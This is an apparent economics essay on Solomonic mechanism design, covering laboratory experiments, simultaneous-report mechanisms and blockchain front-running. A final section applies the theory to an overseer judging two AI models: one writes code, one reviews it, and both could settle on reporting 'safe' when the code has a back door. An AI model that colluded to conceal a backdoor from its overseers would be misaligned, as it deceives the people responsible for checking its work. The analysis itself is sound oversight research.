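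The same approach would make the biblical rule monotonic without a lottery that kills the child in equilibrium. Suppose that when Ann is the mother, Solomon gives her the child with 99% probability and otherwise gives him to Beth. He also lets Ann replace the 1% chance that Beth gets the child with a 1% chance that he dies. By Serrano's rankings, a mother would refuse, but a spiteful impostor would accept. Solomon would still need a complete mechanism that works for two claimants, and he would have to accept giving the child to the wrong woman 1% of the time, even when both women tell the truth.

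## Laboratory tests of the mechanisms, 1996 to 2021

The mechanisms described so far work only if the claimants reason several moves ahead and trust each other to do the same. Since the 1990s, economists have tested this by paying students to play the mechanisms as games. Many players lied, or fought over an object they should have given up according to theory, even when they knew the state for certain.

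### How far ahead people think

Some early tests used a mechanism designed by Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima, which divides a decision into many small parts and fines the first player to change her report. The stakes in each part are so small that a modest fine outweighs any gain from changing a report there. Adding parts strengthens the incentive but requires longer reasoning, because the players have to rule out a change at each part in turn.

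Sefton and Yavas (1996) compared versions with 4, 8 and 12 stages. Aghion and colleagues report that the 4-stage version performed best, even though only the two longer versions gave players the right incentives. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002) then compared a simultaneous version with a sequential one, and concluded that people carry out only a few rounds of elimination or a few steps of backward reasoning. According to Elbittar and Di Giannatale, the sequential version did worse. This counts against Moore and Repullo's expectation that people would find the reasoning easier when they move in turn. But Moore and Repullo's mechanisms have at most three stages, so these results do not settle whether people can play them.

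### Claimants who learn by trial

People who can't work out an equilibrium might still find it by experience. Ponti modelled this with two large populations, one of owners and one of impostors, whose members repeatedly meet at random. In his main model, a move that earns more than another spreads faster, but a small advantage may produce only a slow shift.

In one example of Glazer and Ma's game, the judge knows that the painting is worth 100 to the owner and 50 to the impostor. If both claim it, the second claimant buys it for 75 and the first pays a fine of 10. An owner who moves first and claims the painting gains 100 if the impostor doesn't claim it and loses 10 if the impostor does. She therefore gains on average by claiming it unless more than about 91% of impostors do so too.

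If 95% of impostors fight in the early rounds, owners who claim lose 4.5 on average, so they start to give up. An impostor loses 25 whenever she fights, which should teach her to stop, but she fights only if the owner has claimed. As owners give up, fewer impostors fight and learn to stop. The share who would fight can settle above 91%, and the impostors then keep the paintings without paying.

Ponti found that the game does work if players always switch to the best reply to what others are currently doing. Even a slight chance that the owner will claim then makes fighting a mistake, so impostors stop fighting. The right outcome is also stable under the slower kind of learning if play starts close enough to it.

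Ponti's lottery, which makes a randomly chosen claimant buy the painting when both claim it, works under both kinds of learning, but Moore's version of the game does not. In Moore's version, a first claimant who claims the object and matches every price can deter the other claimant. If enough first claimants play this way at the start, owners may learn to give up.

### Solomon's dispute in the laboratory

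*Solomon's Dilemma* (Ponti, Gantner and colleagues, 2003) compared Glazer and Ma's game with the lottery version. Each player could be an owner in one round and an impostor in another. Elbittar and Di Giannatale report that the two games performed equally well, and that the owner got the object free in only a third of cases. In theory, the lottery version has an advantage when people learn by trial and error, but the results did not show one.

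Elbittar and Di Giannatale (2017), in *Neither I nor you shall have him*, compared Moore's game with Perry and Reny's, in which both players pay the lower bid unless the winner withdraws. The 2010 version of the study describes sessions with 584 students at a university in Mexico City. Each student played ten rounds in the same role, owner or impostor, and was paid for one round chosen at random. Valuations ranged from 0 to 200 pesos (a peso was then worth about ten US cents), and the two players' valuations differed by more than 50 pesos. The fine in Moore's game was 10 pesos.

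In some sessions the players knew each other's valuations, and in others they knew only whose was higher. Perry and Reny's game also came in three forms: sealed bids, a fast clock and a slow clock. In the clock versions, the price rose until one player dropped out, by one peso a second on the fast clock and one peso every five seconds on the slow one. The table shows how often the owner got the object free and how often she got it at any price. The last column leaves out ties in Perry and Reny's game.

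| Mechanism | Valuations known? | Owner gets it free | Owner gets it at any price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | Yes | 35.2% | 74.2% |
| Moore | No | 17.5% | 77.8% |
| Perry and Reny, sealed bids | Yes | 30.6% | 72.5% |
| Perry and Reny, sealed bids | No | 40.0% | 82.1% |
| Perry and Reny, fast clock | Yes | 24.4% | 81.5% |
| Perry and Reny, fast clock | No | 39.3% | 79.9% |
| Perry and Reny, slow clock | Yes | 44.7% | 73.2% |
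| Perry and Reny, slow clock | No | 51.1% | 86.9% |

No version gave the owner her property for free significantly more often than a coin toss would. Owners did get the object more often than they would have by a coin toss, but they frequently had to pay for it. Elbittar and Di Giannatale calculated that fees and bids used up an average of 28% of the money at stake, while giving the object to the wrong player wasted only 7%. Impostors were more likely to fight when they valued the object more.

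Players who knew less about each other did better in Perry and Reny's game and worse in Moore's. The 2017 article suggests that they did better in Perry and Reny's game because impostors were less likely to keep the object when they did not know the owner's valuation. They may have done worse in Moore's game because an owner who moves second has to challenge with a price the impostor won't match, and she has to guess that price if she doesn't know the impostor's valuation. The article also found that both clocks helped Perry and Reny's game give the owner the object for free, although the 2010 analysis had credited only the slow clock.

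Mihara's auction with an entry fee has done much better. Hagiwara and Yonekura (2023), in *King Solomon's dilemma*, tested it in December 2019 with 80 students in Tokyo, half using sealed bids and half using a clock. The valuations followed the same rules as in Mexico City, the players knew only whose valuation was higher, and the entry fee was 50. Over 20 rounds, the owner got the object free 74% of the time with sealed bids and 86.5% of the time with the clock. In the last ten rounds, these figures rose to 83% and 92%.

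The clock makes the right choice easier to see. In a sealed auction, a bidder has to imagine what the other might bid to understand why she should bid her true valuation. With a clock, she only has to decide whether to stay in at the current price. If that price is below her valuation, staying in until it reaches her valuation can't turn out worse than leaving now. Economists call such a strategy *obviously dominant* because its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of departing from it.

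When owners won the sealed auctions, more than half of the losing impostors had bid over their own valuations. In the clock auctions, that fell to a third. However, the clock's effect on how often the owner got the object free was not statistically significant, and each version had only two sessions. The comparison with Mexico City is even weaker, because the Tokyo students played twice as many rounds and both players had to pay 50 if they went to auction.

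A few impostors in Tokyo entered to make the owner pay, and said afterwards that they knew they would have earned more by staying out. Hagiwara and Yonekura suspect that they envied the owners, since nobody changed roles. Spite also cost the students fairly little, because they were guaranteed a minimum hourly wage whatever they lost in the game.

### The fear of being punished for the truth

Aghion and colleagues tested Moore and Repullo's design on a buyer and a seller. The main sessions were at the University of Melbourne in 2009 with 348 students, and follow-up sessions in 2010 and 2013 added 340 people. The item was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, with equal probability, and the price was half the value he announced. The seller could accept or challenge his announcement.

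After a challenge, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and received a counter-offer. The price was 25 if he had said "low" and 75 if he had said "high". If he accepted, the seller received the price and the fine. If he refused, the seller also paid 25 and nobody got the item. The table shows the payoffs for an item worth 70.

| Course of play | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| "High", accepted | 35 | 35 |
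| "High", challenged, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |
| "Low", accepted | 60 | 10 |
| "Low", challenged, buyer takes the offer | 20 | 50 |
| "Low", challenged, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |

A seller who understands the game challenges a false "low", because the buyer will take the counter-offer and she will get 50 instead of 10. She never challenges "high", because the buyer would refuse to pay 75 and she would lose 25 instead of earning 35. The buyer should therefore expect 20 from lying and 35 from telling the truth.

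Each student played ten rounds with perfect information and ten with imperfect signals, always in the same role but with a new partner each round. The experimenters explained every payoff and tested the students' understanding before play began. Buyers chose what to announce for each possible signal before seeing it, so every round showed whether a buyer was prepared to lie.

With perfect information, buyers lied about the value of 30.8% of the high-value items. Sellers challenged 93.4% of the lies and only 4.1% of the true reports of "high". Buyers who had lied took the counter-offer more than 90% of the time. At those rates, a buyer would earn about 33 on average by telling the truth and about 23 by lying and taking any counter-offer. The rate of lying fell a little with practice but levelled off at about a quarter.

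The liars were afraid that the seller would challenge a true report. An honest buyer who was challenged would lose 25, whereas a liar who was challenged was guaranteed at least 20 if he took the counter-offer. A buyer who expected more than one in four true reports to be challenged would do better to lie, even if he was certain to be caught. Buyers who said that a seller was "likely" to challenge a true report lied about 40 percentage points more often than those who said it would never happen.

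To measure these fears more exactly, Aghion and colleagues ran longer sessions with 90 people and paid them for accurate estimates of the sellers' behaviour. The table compares the average estimate with what sellers did. The last two columns show the buyer's average payoff from an item worth 70, calculated from these figures.

| | Chance that a true "high" is challenged | Chance that a lie is challenged | Payoff from the truth | Payoff from lying |
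|---|---|---|---|---|
| What buyers believed | 30.4% | 58.7% | 16.8 | 36.5 |
| What sellers did | 9.1% | 85.0% | 29.5 | 26.0 |

On average, buyers thought that a lie would earn them more than twice as much as the truth, when it would actually earn them less. Even when buyers told the truth, their own estimates implied in 73% of cases that they would have made more by lying. Aghion and colleagues conclude that much of the honesty they observed came from a preference for honesty, and that the mechanism's fines contributed little. Their measurements may exaggerate the fear somewhat, because the correct estimates were close to 0% and 100%, where errors can go in only one direction.

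Buyers did not correct these beliefs with experience, because a buyer who always lies never sees how sellers treat a true report. Ponti's impostors fail to learn for much the same reason. About 27% of the buyers in the longer sessions lied in each of the last ten rounds and in at least 90% of all rounds. These buyers told nearly two-thirds of all the lies.

Another four sessions, with 82 people, tested whether fear caused the lies. Sellers could challenge only a report of "low", which removed the danger. In the second half of these sessions, buyers with perfect information lied just 7.1% of the time. This is good evidence that fear caused the lies and was not merely an excuse for them.

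The simpler game suits disputes where only one party's preferences depend on the state, or where the state determines both parties' preferences together. If each party has something separate to reveal, the judge needs the full design, in which any report can be challenged.

### Adding a little noise

In the rounds with imperfect information, buyer and seller each drew a ball from a container whose contents depended on the item's value. At 5% noise, the container held 19 red balls and one blue if the item was worth 70, and 19 blue and one red if it was worth 20. The next table shows how the players responded. A challenge is false if the seller saw a low signal and heard a report of "low".

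| | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers lied after a high signal | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Sellers challenged a lie after a high signal | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Sellers made false challenges | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Buyers took the offer after an honest "low" | 2.4% | 27.7% | 30.2% |

The last two rows broadly match the theory of noise, in which an honest buyer who is challenged begins to doubt his own signal and sellers exploit his doubt. But the theory predicts that buyers never lie when players are purely self-interested. Aghion and colleagues suggest that a moderate taste for revenge could explain the difference. If honest buyers respond to a challenge by refusing the counter-offer, in order to punish the seller, false challenges are no longer profitable. The game then has a different equilibrium, in which buyers sometimes lie and sellers sometimes don't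 challenge the lies.

Noise also reduced the share of buyers who thought that a seller would always challenge a lie from 42% to 25%, and fewer buyers felt sure that telling the truth was safe. As the second row shows, buyers were too optimistic about getting away with a lie, because sellers still challenged so many lies that lying was unprofitable.

Reducing the noise to 1% halved the rate of false challenges to about 10%, but buyers lied roughly as often as they did with 5% noise. In the simplified game, buyers had no reason to fear a challenge to "high", but 27% of them still lied in the second half of the sessions with 10% noise.

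### Revenge against a justified challenge

Aghion and colleagues deliberately made it expensive for buyers to retaliate. A buyer caught lying about an item worth 70 gets 20 if he takes the counter-offer and −25 if he refuses it. Refusing therefore costs him 45 and the seller 75, or 60 cents for each dollar the seller loses. Estimates from another experiment suggest that people in his position will pay between 17 and 46 cents per dollar, which helps explain why so few of these buyers refused.

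*Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) tested contracts in which revenge was more tempting. It found that large fines provoke people to retaliate even when the challenge against them was justified, so a seller who expects retaliation has reason to leave a lie unchallenged.

Revenge costs far less under the contract for an item worth 14 or 10, where a liar who refuses the counter-offer pays only 6 cents for each dollar he costs the seller. A larger fine makes this worse, because the liar owes his fine either way, but if he refuses, the seller doesn't receive it and must pay a fine herself. Raising the fine from 9 to 20 would increase her loss from 17 to 39, while refusing would still cost him 1. Moore and Repullo's theory sets no upper limit on the fine.

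Fehr and colleagues extended the theory to include a desire to return harm, and found that this explained what people did. They then used the extended theory to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling and wasted little. A judge can therefore allow for vengeful claimants if he has a fair idea of how vengeful they are.

People may also avoid such contracts, since a buyer who expects to be fined for telling the truth has little reason to sign one. Economists have long wondered why contracts like Moore and Repullo's are so rare in practice. Aghion and colleagues suggest that the parties may distrust each other's reasoning or be slightly uncertain about the facts.

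Eric Maskin objected to applying these results to real contracts, because people who write their own contract can discuss beforehand how they will use it and might come to trust each other's judgment. The Melbourne students were strangers who had no such conversation. Aghion and colleagues accepted the point and proposed testing whether talking first would reduce the lying.

### Relying on the other player's next move

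People in these experiments usually chose well when the outcome depended only on their own decision, but did worse when the right choice required them to trust what somebody else would do next. The two simple games for Solomon's dispute show this because they let different players make the final decision.

In Glazer and Ma's simple game, the second claimant makes the final decision. If the owner moves second, she only has to decide whether to pay 75 for a painting she values at 100. If she moves first, she has to trust the impostor not to buy it at a loss. Elbittar and Di Giannatale report that in the experiment by Ponti and colleagues, the object went to the owner 95% of the time when she moved second and 65% when she moved first.

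In Moore's game, the first claimant makes the final decision, which is whether to match the challenger's price. Elbittar and Di Giannatale found that order had the opposite effect in this game, with the owner more likely to get the object when she moved first.

Mihara's auction also fits the pattern. In the sealed-bid version tested in Tokyo, 96.5% of owners correctly entered and about 76% of impostors correctly stayed out. The design may have done well partly because only the impostor has to predict the other claimant's choice.

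Buyers can be right to distrust sellers. In the longer Melbourne sessions, buyers earned 29.5 on average when they told the truth and 26 when they lied. But if sellers had challenged slightly more than 15% of true reports instead of 9%, and had responded to lies as they did, a buyer who cared only about money would have done better to lie.

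## Simpler mechanisms built on simultaneous reports, 2014 to 2023

Richard Holden helped produce both the theorems about noise and the Melbourne experiment, which together exposed the weaknesses of Moore and Repullo's sequential design. He and four other economists then worked on a replacement, the simultaneous report (SR) mechanism. *Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a design for almost any rule.

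An SR mechanism has two stages. In the first, both parties report the state without hearing each other's report. If they agree, the judge carries out the outcome for that state. If they disagree, they face fines, and one of them makes a further choice that tests whose report was right.

### The buyer and seller again

A judge could rebuild the buyer and seller's contract this way. The item is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, and the price should equal its value to the buyer. Both say "high" or "low" at the same time. If they agree, the buyer buys the item for 14 if they said "high" or 10 if they said "low". If they disagree, he pays a fine of 8.5 and chooses between buying the item for 6 and taking a 50% chance of getting it for free. Buying confirms "high", and taking the chance confirms "low". If his choice confirms the seller's report, she receives his fine. Otherwise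 she also pays 8.5, and a third party keeps both fines. The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Reports | Worth 14 | Worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both "high" | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| Both "low" | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Buyer "low", seller "high" | −0.5, 14.5 | −3.5, −8.5 |
| Buyer "high", seller "low" | −0.5, −2.5 | −3.5, 8.5 |

If the item is worth 14, the seller does better by saying "high" whatever the buyer says. The buyer can predict this and prefers 0 to −0.5, so he says "high" too. If the item is worth 10, the buyer does better by saying "low" whatever the seller says. The seller then prefers 10 to −8.5, so she also says "low". In each state, the party a lie would hurt can tell the truth without predicting what the other will say.

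The Melbourne buyers lost more when their true reports were challenged than when they were caught in a lie. But here, a buyer whose item is worth 14 loses 0.5 in any disagreement, whether or not he lied.

### What noise can still do

Suppose, as before, that the seller misreads one item in 100 and the buyer one in 10,000. The seller can no longer defer to the buyer's report, because she has to make her own before she hears his. If she saw "high", she is about 99% sure that the item is worth 14, so she says "high". A buyer who saw "high" does best to say "high" too, so truth-telling is an equilibrium again.

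The bad equilibrium still exists, however. Suppose the item is nearly always worth 10 when the buyer's and seller's signals differ. Both may then say "low" every time, because a buyer who unexpectedly heard "high" could again decide that his own signal was wrong. He would take the half chance, and the seller would lose 8.5. Redesigning the moves cannot remove this danger altogether, because Aghion and colleagues' theorem about outcomes covers every sequential mechanism for a non-monotonic rule.

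Chen and colleagues prove that their mechanisms withstand small amounts of incomplete information about the state. Gans and Holden describe this protection more narrowly, saying that with suitable lotteries it covers "private-value" perturbations, in which each party is sure of its own preferences, as in Eccles and Wegner's two-stage games. In the example, a buyer who knew that the item was worth 14 to him would always buy it for 6, so the seller could safely contradict the buyer's lie. Holden therefore slightly overstated the result when he wrote, in Open Forum's *The economic wisdom of King Solomon*, that the new type of mechanism is "impervious to incomplete information".

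The mechanism also requires weaker assumptions about how people reason. Chen and colleagues prove full implementation under *initial rationalizability*, which assumes that each player begins with a plan that is a best reply to some belief about the other's plan, expects the other to do the same, and so on. The assumption applies only at the start of the game, so it does not restrict what a player concludes after a surprise. Such conclusions caused much of the trouble in the older games.

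In the laboratory, Chen and colleagues found that an SR mechanism was effective at inducing truth-telling, whether players knew the state or had incomplete information. It did better than several earlier mechanisms on both truth-telling and efficiency. They also tested it on a hold-up problem, in which two people can each invest before they trade but may not if they expect the other to capture the gains. The mechanism could induce both to invest efficiently. People were willing to use it when they had the choice, which bears on why contracts that use such mechanisms are rare in practice.

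### A third party instead of a sword

Gans and Holden adapted the mechanism to Solomon's dispute. Their judge can give the child to Ann, to Beth or to a third party, and nobody dies. They assume that the mother would rather see a third party raise her son than a rival who has shown that she is willing to lie. As in their reading of the biblical story, the impostor cares only about getting him herself. The game has these moves:

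1. The judge picks one woman at random as the proposer. The other is the responder.
2. Both name the mother at the same time. If they name the same woman, she gets the child.
3. If they disagree, both pay a fine F, and the proposer names the mother again.
4. If she now agrees with the responder, the woman they both name gets the child, and the responder gets her fine back. If she still disagrees, the child goes to the third party and neither gets a refund.

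Suppose Ann is the mother. She values having custody of her son at 100, a third party having it at 40, and Beth having it at 0. Beth values having custody at 80 and a third party having it at 0. To allow for some spite, suppose also that Beth loses s when Ann wins instead of a third party. The next table uses s = 10 and F = 20, lists Ann's payoff first, and assumes that the proposer makes her best choice after a disagreement.

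| First answers | Ann proposes | Beth proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Both name Ann | 100, −10 | 100, −10 |
| Each names herself | 20, −20 | 20, −20 |
| Both name Beth | 0, 80 | 0, 80 |
| Each names the other | 80, −10 | 0, 60 |

In the first case, Ann proposes. If each woman has named herself, Ann can give way, which hands her son to Beth, or repeat her claim, which sends him to the third party. She pays the fine either way, so she repeats her claim, which is worth 40 to her, while giving way is worth 0. Beth expects this, so she names Ann, which leaves her with −10 instead of the −20 she would get by naming herself.

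If Beth proposes and each has named herself, Beth makes the second choice. If she gives way, she pays the fine and Ann wins, which leaves Beth with −30. Repeating her claim gives her −20, so she repeats it. Ann still does better by telling the truth, because she gets 20 instead of the 0 she would get by naming Beth. Since Ann will name herself, Beth gets −10 by naming Ann and −20 by naming herself, so she again names Ann. If Beth felt no spite, she would be indifferent between giving way and repeating her claim, but Ann would prefer either result to losing her son to Beth. In both cases Ann gets her son at the outset, and nobody pays.

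Ann does better by naming herself whatever Beth says first or does in the second stage, so she does not have to predict Beth's behavior. Beth, however, has to trust Ann to be truthful, as the impostor did in Mihara's auction. When Ann proposes, Beth would do better to gamble on a false claim unless she thinks it more than 90% likely that Ann will name herself. When Beth proposes, the threshold is about 67%.

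### How large the fine can be

Beth will tell the truth only if conceding hurts her less than a disagreement would, so −s must be greater than −F. Ann will insist on the truth against a lying rival only if a third party's custody is worth more to her than the fine, so 40 − F must be greater than 0. The fine must therefore satisfy s < F < 40.

With a fine of 5, Beth would name herself, because she would rather lose 5 than see Ann win. The child would go to the third party, and both women would pay.

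With a fine of 50, the truthful equilibrium would remain, but there would be a second one in which both women name Beth and she gets the child free. Ann could prevent this only by naming herself, which would leave her with 40 − 50 = −10 instead of 0. If Beth's spite were worth an amount s greater than 40, no fine would work. A fine below 40 would send the child to the third party, a fine between 40 and s would make Beth getting the child the only equilibrium, and a fine above s would leave that outcome as one of two equilibria.

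The same range explains why Maskin's limit doesn't rule out this version of Solomon's rule. If Ann is the mother and F is above s, Beth would rather let Ann win than pay F and have a third party take the child. If Beth is the mother and F is below 40, she prefers paying F and having the third party take the child. This makes Beth a whistle-blower in Banerjee and colleagues' sense, and the third-party outcome is her test allocation. The rule is monotonic, so the theorem that leaves the buyer and seller exposed to noise doesn't apply to it.

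Gans and Holden stress that their judge needs to know only how each woman ranks the outcomes, not how much money they are worth to her. That is true if the impostor feels no spite, because any small enough fine will then work. They acknowledge that spite would require a larger fine. The judge then has to know an amount greater than the impostor's spite but less than the mother's dislike of her rival's custody. A larger fine within that range also makes truth-telling safer. With a fine of 35 instead of 20, Beth needs to be only 78% sure of Ann's honesty when Ann proposes, and 58% sure when Beth proposes.

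A spiteful player may also be willing to pay more to do more damage. A disagreement costs Ann 60 plus the fine F, because she ends up with 40 − F instead of 100. If Beth would pay 17 cents for every dollar Ann loses, the fine must exceed about 12 to deter her. If she would pay 40 cents, no fine below 40 is enough. Both rates fall within the estimates cited for the Melbourne buyers, though those estimates concern retaliation against a challenge.

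The design also depends on what the mother thinks of the third party. It would fail if the threat were Solomon's sword, because a mother who would rather lose her son to Beth than see him die would give way in the second stage, and Beth would win by naming herself. The same happens if the mother thinks her son would be better off with a neighbour who desperately wants him than with strangers.

### Guha's malicious claimant

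In 2014 Guha designed a game for the case where the impostor is driven only by spite and would be content if the judge kept the child.

The two claimants say "mine" or "hers" at the same time. If only one says "mine", she gets the prize. If both say "hers", the judge keeps it, and if both say "mine", he keeps it and executes them. Guha then replaces execution with a fine at least as large as the most the impostor could value depriving the owner. Suppose depriving the owner of a painting is worth 60 to the impostor, and the fine is 70. If the owner says "hers", the impostor gets 60 whatever she says. If the owner says "mine", the impostor loses 10 by also saying "mine", since the fine exceeds her gain, and loses nothing by saying "hers". The impostor therefore never does better by saying "mine" than "hers", so the owner can claim her painting.

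If the impostor also values the painting, say at 50, the game needs another rule. The judge now pays each claimant 75 if both say "hers". The owner, who values the painting at 100, is listed first.

| | Impostor says "hers" | Impostor says "mine" |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner says "mine"** | 100, 0 | −70, −10 |
| **Owner says "hers"** | 75, 135 | 0, 110 |

The impostor who wins the painting in Glazer and Ma's game now does strictly better to say "hers", and the owner then prefers 100 to 75. But Guha's judge must know a limit on the impostor's malice as well as a sum that lies between the two women's valuations. The judge's offer of money also makes side deals profitable, as Mihara found in Olszewski's game. If both women say "hers" and the impostor gives the owner 30 of her 75, each ends up with 105, counting the impostor's pleasure at the owner's loss.

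In Guha's mechanism, the owner has to predict what the impostor will say, while the impostor can choose without thinking about the owner. The owner risks a fine of 70 by telling the truth, so she should say "mine" only if she is more than about 74% sure that the impostor will say "hers". In Gans and Holden's game, only the impostor has to predict the other claimant's choice, which seems better when impostors are unpredictable.

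Guha suggests using her game for divorcing couples, family quarrels over land, and patents, where some firms apply only to block a competitor. A patent office would grant a lone application free of charge and fine both applicants if there were two. This assumes that one of them is malicious, so two honest inventors with the same idea would both pay the fine.

If both parties are malicious, the fine has to exceed the malice of the more malicious one. *Testing for Malice* (Guha, 2017) discusses how an experimenter could infer an upper limit for the less malicious party, but the judge needs a limit for the more malicious one, and there is no obvious limit to assume. Guha cites an experiment by Abbink and Herrmann in which 10 to 25% of players destroyed another player's money for no gain. This range shows how common malice is but gives little indication of how much anyone would pay to act on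 it.

### Stolen payments on a blockchain

The most developed practical proposal concerns theft from smart contracts. A blockchain is a public record that many computers keep jointly, and a smart contract is a program on it that pays out automatically when someone submits proof that they did a task. Payment claims are visible for a short time before they enter the record. A bot can copy a worker's proof, substitute its own payment address and offer a higher transaction fee so that its claim is processed first. This is a form of *front-running*. *SoK* (Eskandari, Moosavi and Clark, 2019) defines front-running as profiting from early access to privileged information about upcoming transactions.

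The contract can confirm that somebody did the work, but both claims contain the same proof. Only the worker and whoever runs the bot know which claim is genuine. Gans and Holden show that the possibility of theft can stop the work from being done at all. If the payment is 100, a bot will offer a fee of up to 100 to go first, so the worker can't recover the cost of the task and is better off not starting. Encrypting claims would prevent this but would require changes to the whole platform. Naming the payee in advance would also prevent it, but would end the anonymity that the system is meant to preserve.

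Gans and Holden (2023), in *A Solomonic Solution to Blockchain Front-Running*, propose a contract clause under which both claimants can lose the payment. After the first claim, the contract waits for a fixed period and pays if no other claim arrives. If a second claim arrives, the contract selects one of the two claimants at random and lets that claimant withdraw. If the selected claimant withdraws, the other receives the payment. If the selected claimant insists, the contract destroys the money or sends it to a third party.

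Suppose each claim costs a fee of 1, and the worker would feel a loss of 5 if the bot got her payment. If the contract selects her, she gets −5 by withdrawing and 0 by insisting, so she insists. If it selects the bot, the bot gets nothing whatever it does. A false claim therefore always loses the bot the fee of 1, so it makes none, and the worker collects her 100. The fee deters false claims as the fine does in Solomon's game, but it is never refunded.

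The figure of 5 could be any positive number, but it can be zero only if the worker insists even when she gains nothing by it. If insisting requires a second message with another fee of 1, the figure must be more than 1. Gans and Holden suggest avoiding this by letting her write "insist" into her original claim. A worker who doesn't mind who else gets the money can then commit to insisting before any bot appears. In that case, neither claimant's preferences depend on the truth. The worker is safe because she moves first, as the bot has no proof to copy until she submits hers.

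The clause works only if the worker's claim arrives in time. If congestion delays it past the waiting period, a lone bot takes everything. A longer period reduces that risk but delays payment to honest workers. Two people who had each earned a reward would also look like a worker and a thief, and might together destroy the reward.

It also assumes that false claimants want only money. Anyone willing to lose a fee of 1 can put a payment of 100 at risk. If the contract returned disputed payments to the person who owes the money, that person would have a reason to make a false claim, so Gans and Holden would destroy those payments or give them to a charity that the public can verify.

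Gans and Holden published code for the clause and tried it on Ethereum, a large blockchain, with a waiting period of 60 seconds. Random selection is awkward to program there, so their version selects the most recent claimant, who is probably the worker because bots pay to be early. They report no use by anyone else. They put total gains from front-running at almost $1 billion between January 2020 and early 2022, but most of that came from exploiting price differences, which their clause does not address. In a later version, they also propose using the mechanism for impersonation on Twitter, disputes over internet domain names and splits of a blockchain into rival versions.

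## Claimants whose wants do not depend on the truth

In almost all the games described so far, the judge relies on the truth affecting what a claimant wants. The mother would rather see her son alive with her rival than dead, the owner would pay more than the impostor, and the buyer takes a counter-offer only if the item is good. If two AI models' only goal is to have their answers accepted, that goal is the same whatever the truth is, so the judge can't use it to tell them apart. Ben-Porath and Lipman proved that if the messages available to the models also don't depend on the truth, no mechanism can fully implement the judge's rule.

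### Why the game is the same in both states

Suppose model A wrote a program, model B reviewed it, and both know whether it contains a back door. A wants the overseer to accept the answer "safe", and B wants the overseer to accept "flawed". Each gets 10 points if the overseer accepts its preferred answer and 0 otherwise, and neither cares about anything else. The overseer wants to accept the true answer.

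A game consists of its players, the moves open to them at each point, and how much each player likes every possible ending. None of these depends on whether the back door exists. Each model can type the word "safe" in either state and ranks the endings the same way in both. The overseer has to fix the rules without knowing the state, so the same moves also lead to the same ending in both.

Let Γ(s) be the game that a mechanism Γ creates in state s. If preferences and possible messages are the same in states s and s′, then Γ(s) = Γ(s′), and the two games have the same equilibrium outcomes. Full implementation of a rule f requires every equilibrium outcome to equal f(s) in state s and f(s′) in state s′, so f(s) must equal f(s′). The overseer can therefore fully implement only a rule whose outcome does not depend on the back door.

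The proof works for any number of claimants and moves. It also works for any definition of equilibrium, because identical games have identical equilibria.

Partial implementation is still possible, because the models know whether the program is flawed or safe and could play a different equilibrium in each case. But the overseer's rules could not stop them from playing the "safe" equilibrium even when the program is flawed.

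### Fines without a difference in wants

Running Moore and Repullo's challenge mechanism on the two models shows how it fails:

1. A stands by "safe" or withdraws. If it withdraws, the overseer accepts "flawed".
2. If A stands by its answer, B agrees or challenges. If B agrees, the overseer accepts "safe".
3. After a challenge, the overseer accepts neither answer. A pays a fine of 20 points and chooses between two prizes, x and y. Choosing x confirms "safe", and B also pays 20. Choosing y confirms "flawed", and B receives A's fine.

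The design requires A to prefer x if the program is safe and y if it is flawed. But A cares only about points, so it prefers the larger prize in both states. The table gives the payoffs for two possible pairs of prizes, with A's payoff first. The payoffs are the same whether or not the back door exists.

| Course of play | x is 3 points, y is 5 | x is 5 points, y is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A withdraws | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
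| A stands by "safe", B agrees | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| A stands by "safe", B challenges | −15, 20 | −15, −20 |

With the first pair, B gains from any challenge, so A withdraws and the overseer accepts "flawed" even if the program is safe. With the second, B loses by challenging, so A stands by its answer and the overseer accepts "safe" even if the program is flawed. If the prizes were equal, A could choose either one in either state, and both results would be equilibria. Raising the fine to 2,000 would make a challenge more costly for one side but would not favour the truthful model.

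The overseer therefore needs the truth to affect the models in some other way. It might do so through a preference for honesty, the evidence they can produce, or a stake in what happens to the program. It might also affect their beliefs about each other's reports, which peer prediction uses.

### A slight preference for honesty

*Role of honesty in full implementation* (Matsushima, 2008) showed that even a small dislike of lying can eliminate unwanted equilibria. In its model, claimants dislike lying when it doesn't improve their own welfare. With three or more claimants, the judge needs only small fines and doesn't need to know their preferences in detail.

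Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, used a similarly weak assumption. A *partially honest* claimant tells the truth if, given what the others report, doing so is at least as good for her as lying. She still lies whenever she can gain by it.

With at least three claimants, the judge can implement any rule that satisfies no veto power if at least one claimant is partially honest, even if the judge doesn't know which one. As in Maskin's mechanism, each claimant names a state, an outcome and a whole number. If all of them, or all but one, name the same state and the same outcome, and the judge wants that outcome in that state, they get it. Otherwise, the claimant who named the largest number chooses the outcome.

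Maskin's mechanism can rule out a shared lie only if somebody can get a better outcome by dissenting. Here a lone dissenter does not change the outcome, so the partially honest claimant loses nothing by telling the truth and prefers to do so. The shared lie is therefore not an equilibrium. But the mechanism still has claimants compete by naming large numbers, a device that Moore and Repullo found unconvincing.

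This approach is less powerful with two claimants. If the overseer can only accept "safe" or "flawed" and cannot impose fines, the models face the same conflict the two women faced when Solomon had only three outcomes. Each would need a message that wins whatever the other says. Dutta and Sen show that the judge can usually avoid this conflict if he has an outcome that both claimants like less than anything he wants to implement.

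### A mechanism for one decision-maker and one witness

*Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Kartik, Tercieux and Holden, 2013) presents a much simpler design for two claimants. Both report the state at the same time. The judge acts on the first claimant's report and fines her if the second claimant's report differs. The second claimant, in effect a witness, never pays a fine and cannot directly affect the outcome.

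Suppose that in the models' dispute, A's report decides the answer and B is the witness. The fine is 20 points, and B gets the equivalent of 0.1 points from telling the truth. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Reports | Program is flawed | Program is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Both "flawed" | 0, 10.1 | 0, 10 |
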